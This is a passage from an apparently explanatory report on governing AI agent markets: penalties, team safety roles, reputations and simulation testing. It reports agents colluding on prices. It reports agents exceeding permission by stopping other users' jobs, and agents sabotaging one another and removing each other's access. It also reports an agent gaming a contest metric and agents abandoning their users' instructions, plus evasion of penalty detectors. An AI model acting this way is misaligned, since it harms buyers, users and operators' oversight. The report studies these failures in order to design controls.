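| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforced penalties reduced the average score in all six pairings.

Enforcement involved two programs, neither of which was a language model:

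1. After each round, a detector compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds and opened a case if they crossed them.
2. A controller looked up the penalty in a published list. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and ended with a temporary suspension.
3. Both firms saw their own status, their rival's status and instructions for returning to good standing.
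4. Two rounds of improved conduct earned a credit that could reduce later fines.
5. The controller recorded every step in a log that nobody could alter.

The existence of penalties was usually not enough to make the firms comply. The controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

Whether a penalty deters a seller depends on its size and on how likely the seller is to receive it. *Institutional AI* expresses this as:

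pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty, including sales lost during a suspension. The five laptop sellers each make $180 a day more by colluding than by competing. If the operator has a 5% chance of catching them each day, the penalty must cost each seller at least $180 ÷ 0.05 = $3,600. If better records raise the chance to 20%, $900 is enough. A fine equal to one day's extra profit would be too small to deter them in either case.

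The experiment probably overstates how well this would work in a real market. The detector and the final score used the same measures of specialisation and concentration, so agents could improve their score by avoiding the pattern that triggered the detector. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in the same simulated market, although they collected the reported runs afterwards. Agents under enforcement received feedback every round, including advice to produce both products, while those under the written ban saw the same fixed text throughout. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the advice rather than the fines. A condition with the same feedback but no penalties would be needed to separate the two.

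### Harm that is nobody's job to prevent

Penalties work when someone has broken a rule, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in which every agent did its assigned job and nobody checked the result. A manager agent divided a programming project into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. The coding agents could not message one another, but every agent could read the shared files.

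Their main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

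The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually made less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. The second task was to recommend news articles, with a safety goal of avoiding misinformation and a business goal of attracting views.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Share of recommended articles free of misinformation, team compared with single agent |
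|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12–17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

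Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real patient data, noticed that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often. Some agents saw the problem but described it as another agent's responsibility, explained it away or did not mention it.

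The next table gives the estimated gain over the basic team, across all five models, from attempts to make teams behave more like a single agent. The last column shows how much of the sepsis gain disappears after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain on sepsis | Gain on news | Share of sepsis gain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points | 84% |
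| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to edit anyone's files. The manager wrote the specification, which set out the program's safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The specification barely changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each of them more cautious.

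Group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal on the sepsis task but slightly hurt Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, also did not reliably help. Unlike the coders in either case, the lead had a duty that no other agent shared and the power to act on it.

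The case for diffusion of responsibility is weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage. At least one agent noticed harm in only about 7% of the basic teams' runs on that task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. The researchers also observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, so even the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

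A higher safety score is not always better, because a program can catch every case of sepsis by treating everyone, at four times the intended cost. With Mythos Preview, teams with both a lead and a specification caught more cases than the single agent, so they may have been more cautious than an operator would want.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Unlike the coding teams, which shared a goal, the market's agents work for owners who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users had to share a limited resource. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, including teams whose agents could message each other.

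| What users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling all agents the order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled successfully | 71% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
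| A group order or booking | About twice the teams' success rate | | Software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages |

In the computing budget scenario, responsibility got lost as the group grew. When teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything with the jobs fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some models had the opposite problem. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an operator that looks only at the total result could end up rewarding it.

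A lead with no jobs of its own was the right remedy for the computing budget. Teams did better with one even if it could only give advice. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent acting for everyone, but teams of sixteen did not.

But having a lead barely helped with group orders. When scenarios that had ended in a failed order were simply rerun with Opus 5 agents, 46% succeeded. Allowing only a lead to check out raised this to 47%. In nearly all the original runs, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before the message reached it. Having the software block payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

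More communication did not help in the clinic either. Opus 5 teams whose members could not message each other directly succeeded 81% of the time, versus 70% for teams whose members could, perhaps because the teams without messaging could still share patient notes. Three plain instructions raised the messaging teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

The market can't use a single agent for everyone, because buyers wouldn't want the seller's agent to bargain for them, but it can still apply the other remedies. If 40 repair shops want the same delivery slots, the operator's software can publish an order of priority. If three traders order a shipment together, the software can hold the payment until each trader's agent has read the others' messages. Systems that arise without a designer may have nobody to appoint a lead or write the instructions, as Paliskara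 and colleagues point out, but this market has an operator.

### Three agents that could lock one another out

Anthropic studied what happens when agents' instructions conflict and nobody has authority to resolve the conflict. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

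With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and in many runs one agent ended the dispute by taking away the others' access. Sometimes all but one agent gave up. In other runs, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage, agreed to a truce and asked for a person to decide.

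Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some runs Mythos agents first locked the other agents out and restored their access later, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

Even a peaceful settlement can be unfair to the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

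Each agent in this experiment could undo the others' work and remove their access. Wikipedia lets nearly everyone undo edits, but no editor may revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Only a small group of elected administrators can remove someone's access, and they have no special say over what articles contain. The market should also separate these powers, because if any seller could suspend a rival, the fastest agent would win every dispute.

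### A central authority is also a hub

A safety lead or moderator with power over 10,000 agents is a hub, and hubs were the easiest place to attack in the naming games. If an attacker deceives the lead, or the lead makes a mistake, the bad decision reaches every agent. A lead that runs on the same model as 6,000 of the market's agents may also miss whatever they miss.

If the position is left empty, an unofficial leader may fill it, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. An appointed authority at least has an identifiable owner and rules that others can check.

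The danger depends on what the hub can do. A moderator only needs to delay or reverse certain actions, not supply other agents' beliefs as the stubborn agent at the centre of a star does. The controller in *Institutional AI* could apply only the penalties on the published list, and only when the evidence met the stated conditions. It refused 244 requests for suspension, about twenty for each one it carried out. No one could persuade it to make an exception, but agents could still learn to stay just below its thresholds.

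Splitting up the work adds further protection. If one program detects suspicious conduct, another applies the penalty and a person hears complaints, deceiving one of them isn't enough. The advisory lead for the computing budget is encouraging because it improved results without the power to change anyone's jobs. On the sepsis task, however, the successful lead could edit everything, and the study did not test one that could only advise. The operator could start with a lead that can pause actions but not rewrite them, and extend its powers only if problems persist.

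### Who may undo what

In the market, people or programs that can act quickly should be limited to steps that others can easily reverse. Actions with more serious consequences can be left to slower decisions.

| Action | Who may take it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the page that defines "tested" | Any buyer's or seller's agent | Any other agent, up to three times a day |
| Hide a post | A program, within seconds | A moderator, if the author objects |
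| Pause a payment for up to two days | The safety lead | The operator's staff |
| Fine a seller | A program, using a published list | The appeals panel |
| Suspend an account | The operator's staff, after a warning and a fine | The appeals panel |
| Halt all trading in a product | One named member of staff | The same person, with published reasons |

The operator should log all these actions where every agent can see them, except details that would help agents collude, such as rival sellers' prices. The limit of three reversals has to apply to each owner rather than each account, because an owner with 30 accounts could otherwise make 90 reversals.

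### Who answers for the market

Each of the five laptop owners can answer for their own agent, but not for a price that all five agents produced together. That responsibility has to lie with the operator. The operator should assign it to one named person in the company, because the sepsis experiment suggests that a duty given to everyone could go undone.

That person needs a written specification for the whole population. It could require, for example, that at least 95% of laptops sold as "tested" pass the two-hour diagnostic, that the price of common models stays within a stated distance of sellers' costs, and that no false safety notice stays up for more than ten minutes. The safety lead can check these figures daily and pause whatever is causing a problem, while the named person decides what to do next.

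The person in charge may have reasons to ignore problems. An operator that earns 5% of every sale makes $14.50 on a laptop that sells for $290 but only $10 on one that sells for $200. Whoever is responsible for the market should therefore not report to staff whose bonuses depend on sales.

### How an agent appeals

Even an accurate detector will punish many innocent agents if few are guilty. Suppose 100 of the market's 10,000 agents are colluding, and a detector catches 90% of them each month while wrongly accusing 1% of the rest. It flags 90 guilty agents and 99 innocent ones. *Institutional AI* sets its thresholds to keep false accusations low and gives firms several ways to regain good standing. A firm can do so by waiting or by changing its conduct, but not by showing that the accusation was wrong.

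Anthropic observes that agents currently enter markets with "no court to appeal to". Wikipedia built something close to a court. An editor in a dispute could first ask other editors to comment, then turn to volunteer mediators, and finally go to an arbitration committee of 12 to 16 elected volunteers. The committee examined the full record of everyone's behavior and published its decision, which could ban someone from an article or from the whole site. It ruled on conduct and left the article's content to the editors.

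The market could use a shorter version:

1. The program that issues a fine states the rule, the evidence and the deadline for an appeal.
2. The agent may reply at once, and a different program checks for simple errors, such as a sale recorded twice.
3. If the fine stands, the owner, not the agent, may take the case to a panel of people who had no part in the original decision.
4. The panel reads the log, gives its reasons in public and refunds the fine if the seller was innocent.

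Appeals should require the owner's involvement because an agent can write an appeal in seconds and has no reason not to appeal every time. If all 189 flagged agents reached the panel and each case took 15 minutes, the panel would need about 47 hours a month. The operator should collect a fine only after the deadline passes or the panel decides, but a suspension for suspected fraud has to start immediately, so the panel should hear those cases first. If the panel keeps overturning fines that come from the same threshold, the operator should change the threshold.

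## Giving agents identities and reputations

A suspension only works if the suspended seller can't come back. If its owner can register a new account in a minute, the suspension keeps the seller out for only that long. The market's operator therefore has to decide what an agent's name refers to, what record is attached to it and who can read that record.

### When a good name deters cheating

Suppose a seller can ship a faulty laptop and keep the money. It gains once, but buyers stop trusting its name and it has to start again under a new one. Let v be what an established name earns per round and w what a new name earns. From the next round on, the cheat earns w instead of v. If d is again the discount factor, the cheat's total loss is:

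(v − w) × (d + d² + d³ + …) = d(v − w) ÷ (1 − d)

Cheating doesn't pay when the one-off gain is smaller than the deterrent. With d = 0.9 and an established name that earns $2 a round more than a new one, the deterrent is 0.9 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = $18. That is enough to stop a seller from fitting a worn battery to save $15, but not from committing a $200 fraud.

If new names are free and buyers trust them at once, v equals w and the deterrent is zero, even if the operator records every fraud.

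The formula assumes that a new name never becomes as good as an old one. If it does so after ten rounds, the deterrent falls from $18 to about $11.70. Letting sellers build a reputation quickly helps honest newcomers, but it also helps cheats who start again under a new name.

### What free names cost honest newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how well a community can do when anyone can change names. In their model, players meet a random partner each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a partner's current name.

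If names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish only those who cheated. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

One arrangement that survives occasional mistakes has newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes take advantage of them. Players who have been through this have a reason to keep the same name. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where mistakes happen, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the dues lower the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95.

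In a real market, newcomers might pay these dues by accepting lower prices or slower payment. Agents therefore distrust newcomers partly because it is easy to take a new name, and asking agents to be more welcoming would also make it easier for cheats to return.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured how much an established name helps a seller in a real market. A dealer with more than 2,000 positive ratings sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots on eBay. In each pair, he sold one lot, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his own name. He sold 63% of the lots listed under that name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. The price estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1%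 to 19%, and is based on the 151 of 198 pairs in which at least one lot sold.

Bad ratings mattered less than the researchers expected. In a second experiment with 35 pairs, they found no sign that one or two negative ratings lowered what buyers would pay a new seller. Yet bad ratings did help predict later ones. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings received a neutral or negative rating on 2.5% of sales if they already had such a rating, and on 0.7% if they had none. Bidders may not have reacted because they saw only a net score unless they clicked for details. If buyers overlook a bad rating, a seller who cheats can keep trading under the same name.

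If the 8.1% premium applied to the market's $290 laptops, an established name would be worth about $23.50 per sale. For a seller with one sale a day and d = 0.9, the deterrent would be about $211. Shipping a worthless machine saves the seller the $200 that a working one costs, so reputation would only just prevent the fraud. If a seller could earn the full premium under a new name after ten days, the deterrent would drop to about $138 and the fraud would be profitable.

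A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because buyers trust the seller with more money at once. If the same seller has five paid orders waiting, it can gain $1,000 by shipping five worthless machines, but it still has only one reputation to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, derive conditions under which the temptation grows with reputation. They suggest requiring a deposit that increases with the money a seller handles, which the seller forfeits if it cheats. In the example, a deposit of about $160 per open order would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. However, deposits tie up honest sellers' money, and the result comes from a mathematical model rather than observations of agents.

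### What a name means when agents can be copied

The calculations so far assume that each name belongs to the same seller from one round to the next, but an agent's owner can break that assumption in several ways.

The simplest way to exploit a good name is to copy the agent that uses it. An owner could start 20 copies, have each take payment for a laptop that doesn't exist, and lose only one name. A limit on open orders therefore has to apply to the combined total for all copies using the same name.

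An owner could also secretly swap in a malicious model after an agent has built up a high reputation (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). Buyers would still see the old record, but they could no longer infer much from it about how the agent behaves.

Whether an agent is still the same agent after its model is replaced depends on why someone is asking. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its lasting identity record, memory and code, and treats the model as replaceable. This definition suits an owner who wants unfinished work to continue after an upgrade. A buyer cares more about whether the agent will behave as it did before, which depends heavily on the model.

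*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to check whether swapping an agent's model has changed its behaviour. The tester gives the old and new versions the same decisions and checks whether they disagree more than repeated runs of the old version do. For example, if two runs of the old version disagree on 5 of 100 listings but the old and new versions disagree on 20, the swap has probably changed the agent's behaviour. The market's operator could send such test cases at random times, since an owner may not announce a swap.

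An agent that starts each session with an empty memory can't recognise a seller that cheated it yesterday, so it needs an external record of past dealings. An agent that exists for a single task has no later rounds in which a bad reputation could lose it business. Its discount factor is in effect zero, so only its owner has a reason to protect its reputation. This is a strong argument for attaching reputations to owners as well as to agents.

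### Two experiments on whom agents believe

Records matter more if agents are poor at judging one another without them. Anthropic tested this in two ways.

In the first experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score.

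The second experiment tested whether agents would listen to one that disagreed with the group. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts only one agent knew favoured the right one. For the group to choose well, one agent had to realise that its private information was decisive, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus.

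Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

### Why more or less trust doesn't fix both

The agents were too trusting in the first experiment and not trusting enough in the second. Anthropic points out that raising or lowering trust everywhere would therefore fix one failure and worsen the other.

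Suppose an agent hears equal numbers of lies and decisive truths, each from a single source, and believes the same share of both. It will be wrong half the time, whatever that share is. If it believes 30%, it accepts 30% of the lies and rejects 70% of the truths. If it believes 80%, it accepts 80% of the lies and rejects 20% of the truths.

The agent can improve only by treating sources differently. Suppose 80% of the truths come from sources with good records, and 80% of the lies from sources with bad ones. An agent that believes sources with good records 90% of the time and those with bad records 10% accepts 74% of the truths (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% of the lies. Its error rate falls from 50% to 26%.

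These figures are invented. A record can also mislead, as it did when Abedini and colleagues' attacker answered honestly at first and lied later. Nor can a record help other agents recognize a truthful newcomer. If an agent with no history reports that a laptop battery overheats, the others need a way to check the claim itself, such as asking the operator to test the battery. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness.

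### Who could issue names and keep records

Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same owner. Without this, one owner can register many agents and have them praise one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. Payment companies already provide part of such a system. When an agent makes a purchase through Mastercard's Agent Pay, the shop and the banks can tell that an agent made it.

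*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes four parts to an agent's identity: a fingerprint of its code, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic key that marks it as an agent, and a record of who owns it and gave it authority. The behavioural fingerprint is meant to reveal whether someone has secretly changed the agent's model, and the ownership record is meant to establish who is liable.

On the open internet, no authority can require every agent to register. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that many institutions would run jointly and that would record agents' accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that these records would come from agents' reports about one another, so groups of agents could distort them, and no operator would be responsible for the resulting score.

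ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents, has no central operator. It keeps its records on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard's first months on three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
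| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. That doesn't prove the accounts had the same owner, but reviewers in the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which suggests automation.

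The standard stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. It also lets owners transfer names, so a cheat could buy a name that already has a good record. Its designers intended other services to filter and combine the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that reliable filters had yet to emerge.

### Making a false record expensive

Suppose a seller has 20 ratings that average 80 out of 100 and wants to reach 90. It needs 20 false ratings of 100, because (20 × 80 + 20 × 100) ÷ 40 = 90. At Ethereum's median cost, the false ratings would total $1.10.

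If the market accepted ratings only from paying buyers, the seller would have to stage 20 sales to its own accounts. At a 5% commission on each $290 laptop, those sales would cost it $290 (20 × $14.50). But the seller could stage sales of $5 cables instead and pay only $5 in commission, so the market should weight each rating by the amount paid. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying ratings to verified transactions, limiting each owner's influence, and using a median or trimmed average so that a single extreme rating can't move the score.

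*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by calculating separate seller ratings for each buyer from payments alone. It starts with the sellers a buyer already uses, finds other buyers who paid them, and looks at which other sellers those buyers paid. Fake accounts gain little by paying one another unless payments also connect them to the buyer's own network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard recommendation method.

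Even an accurate reputation score isn't enough for a buyer to decide how much money to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent may expose its owner to unlimited loss if it bases payment decisions directly on a score. The market therefore needs spending limits as well as ratings.

### Names that protect privacy and admit newcomers

Verified names create a privacy problem, because anyone who can link a household's agent to its owner can follow what the household buys and sells. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which each person can get only one name per market, but nobody can connect it to them:

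1. The household proves its identity to an intermediary and submits its chosen name in encrypted form, like a letter in a sealed envelope.
2. The intermediary checks that the household has not already received a name for this market.
3. It signs the name without seeing it, as if signing an envelope with carbon paper inside.
4. The household waits for a random time before using the name, so that the intermediary can't match it to the latest request.

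A suspended household could not get a second name for the same market, though it might still borrow a relative's identity. Its purchases would stay private, but the operator would find it harder to recover money from an owner it can't identify, so it might ask for a larger deposit.

An entry fee would be simpler but could exclude people with little money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players feel a fee 100 times as strongly as rich ones. Cheating once gains 1 point, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the rich. That fee would feel like a loss of at least 100 points to a poor player, who expects to earn only 10 from taking part and so would stay away.

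The market can reduce the dues by holding a new seller's payment until the buyer has tested the laptop. An honest seller then only has to wait for the money, although waiting can be hard on a small trader who needs the cash. This control matters most for new sellers, because they have almost no reputation to lose.

Upgrades need a similar compromise. If changing an agent's model erased its whole record, owners would put off useful upgrades. The operator could keep the parts of the record that depend on the owner, such as whether refunds arrived, and reset the parts that depend on the model, such as the accuracy of repair advice.

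### When reputation creates hubs or helps colluders

Reputation can also create hubs. If every buying agent chooses the highest-rated seller, a seller with 496 satisfied buyers out of 500 will take all the business from one with 495. As with popularity rankings, a tiny difference decides who gets the next sale and the next rating. The operator could instead show only whether each seller meets a standard, and list the sellers that do in random order.

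Lasting names also help colluders. The five laptop sellers can remember which rivals kept the price at $290 last month and which one didn't. They could praise one another and give bad ratings to a sixth seller that charges less. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this among the attacks on rating systems in general. Accepting ratings only from paying buyers makes the attack more expensive, since the five would have to buy from the sixth before rating it.

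The operator could make sellers harder to recognize by hiding their names in private quotes until the buyer has paid. A rival posing as a buyer would then see a low price without learning who offered it. But the quote would also have to leave out the seller's exact record and show only that it meets the standard, because a record of 496 satisfied buyers out of 500 could identify the seller as easily as its name.

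## Testing the population before it opens and watching it afterwards

The market's operator now has a full design, with at most 24 links per agent, a chronological front page, private quotes, a safety lead and reputations that follow owners. Each part is based on experiments with other agents in other settings, and nobody has tried the parts together. The operator can fill a copy of the market with agents and try to make it fail before any household can lose money.

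The operator doesn't own the 10,000 agents, so it has to build stand-ins. It can run them on the market's three models in the proportions that owners have disclosed. It should also ask some owners to lend it their agents' real instructions, because the wording matters a great deal.

### A test in five steps

Suppose the operator worries most that "tested" will lose its meaning. It could proceed in this order:

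1. Set the pass mark. A run fails if, after 30 simulated days, most new listings use "tested" for laptops that have not had the two-hour diagnostic. The market passes if no more than 10 runs in each set of 200 fail.
2. Measure single agents in the surroundings they will have. Give each one 24 links and a page of its neighbours' listings, and count how often it copies a looser use of the word. Baumann and Starnini's predictions went wrong when they used answers from agents with a different number of contacts.
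3. Put all the agents on the planned network and let them trade with nobody trying to disrupt them. If they do worse than the single agents' answers predict, the interaction between them is probably adding to the problem.
4. Insert 300 committed agents that always use the loose meaning. Place them at the hubs in one set of runs, at random in another and at the edge, where agents have the fewest links, in a third. In Passaro and colleagues' naming games, this choice changed the median critical mass more than tenfold.
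5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with another wiring and another mix of models.

The pass mark is set before the test because an operator under pressure to open could otherwise pick whichever measure the market happened to pass. If a bad design has a 5% chance of passing any one measure by luck, and the operator tries 20 unrelated measures, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing down the hypothesis, the one component that will change, everything that stays fixed and the result that would count as evidence. They also record the starting conditions and the random seeds, which are numbers that let someone repeat a program's random choices.

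### How much 200 runs can tell

If a share p of runs fail in the long run, the share that fails in n runs will typically miss it by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 runs and a true rate of one half, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The measured rate will usually fall within two standard errors, or 7 points, of the true rate. Comparing two designs is harder because both measured rates have sampling error.

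| Runs of each design | Standard error at a rate of one half | Difference between two designs that chance would rarely produce |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 25 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 800 | 1.8 points | 5 points |

Estimates of rates close to zero have smaller margins of error. If 10 of 200 runs fail, the true rate is probably below 9%. But even if no run fails, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, so 200 runs can't rule out a rare disaster.

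A run with 10,000 agents counts as one result, because the agents in it influence one another. The test therefore needs many runs, which makes it expensive. If each agent makes 30 decisions per run, at a tenth of a cent each, 200 runs cost $60,000. Testing four versions of the population (no committed agents, or committed agents in one of three positions) with two wirings and two mixes of models would take 16 sets of runs and cost $960,000. The operator could save most of this by replacing live agents with tables of their measured responses, as Passaro and colleagues did, and using live agents only to check a few runs.

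### Is the network or the model at fault?

If the market fails, the operator needs to know whether to rewire its network or restrict which models may join. A crossed design, which runs every network with every model, can help answer this. The failure rates below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Network with hubs | 40% | 12% |
| Network with a cap on links | 10% | 10% |

The effect of the cap depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. The cap prevents three-quarters of the failures with model A, but with model B it makes a difference of only 2 points, too small to detect in 200 runs. An operator that tested only model A would therefore blame the network, while one that tested only the network with hubs would blame the model.

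Researchers disagree about which factor matters more. In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (May 2026), Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argue that the connections between agents determine safety, and that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, do not. They gave 5,760 invented loan applications to four agents with fixed roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last one decided. In the other, all four judged separately and another agent combined their answers.

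The order in which the agents spoke changed how many loans they approved, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the size of this effect. One passage implies a spread of about 28 points between orders for small models and gives 14 for large ones. Another gives 59 points for small models and at least 21 for large ones. In both passages the spread is smaller for large models, although Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models strengthen such effects.

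Their evidence that large models defer to earlier speakers is also incomplete. Large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. But copies of one model that read the same application would often agree even without seeing each other's answers. To measure deference, the researchers would need to compare these figures with the agreement among agents that judged separately.

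The second arrangement provides direct evidence against the claim that weights don't matter. It used the same network and the same roles with both of these models:

| Model | Applicants with weak credit approved | Applicants with strong credit approved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 95% | 100% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 90% |

The small model approved nearly everyone, while the large one still distinguished between applicants. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the small model's failure to a lack of ability. Models also differed widely on identical networks in Passaro and colleagues' naming games and Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task.

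### One sentence against eight networks

Instructions are a third factor, and they can matter more than the structure of the network. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, July 2026), 16 agents searched a grid for the square with the highest hidden payoff. Over 15 rounds, each agent saw the guesses and payoffs of three neighbours. The researchers used eight networks, in which the average distance between two agents ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 links.

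With the standard instructions, 7,677 of 7,680 first guesses were the exact centre of the grid, so agents learned almost nothing from one another in the first round. Adding one sentence that told agents to make their first guess at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, whereas the average payoff varied by less than 3 points across the full range of networks.

The sentence also changed whether the network mattered. The researchers found no clear difference between networks without it, but when it was included, each extra link in the average distance between agents lowered the payoff by about 1.4 points. If they had used only the standard instructions, they would have concluded that the network's structure was unimportant.

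These results don't show that instructions generally matter more than networks. Every agent in all eight networks had three links, so the study didn't test hubs, which made the largest difference in the naming games. It also used only one language model. He and colleagues note that ranking instructions against networks would require a crossed design.

On this evidence, there is no general answer to whether the network or the model is at fault. The market's operator controls the network's structure but not the owners' models or instructions, so it should prefer a structure that passes with every mix of agents it expects over one that does better with one mix but fails with another.

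### Small choices that change the outcome

A test's result can also depend on details that its designer never thought of as choices. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, varied such details in a robustness audit, which checks whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the set-up. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions that described each player as strategic and keen to maximise its own payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time when the researchers wrote this description as prose, but 23% of the time when they wrote it as a list of points.

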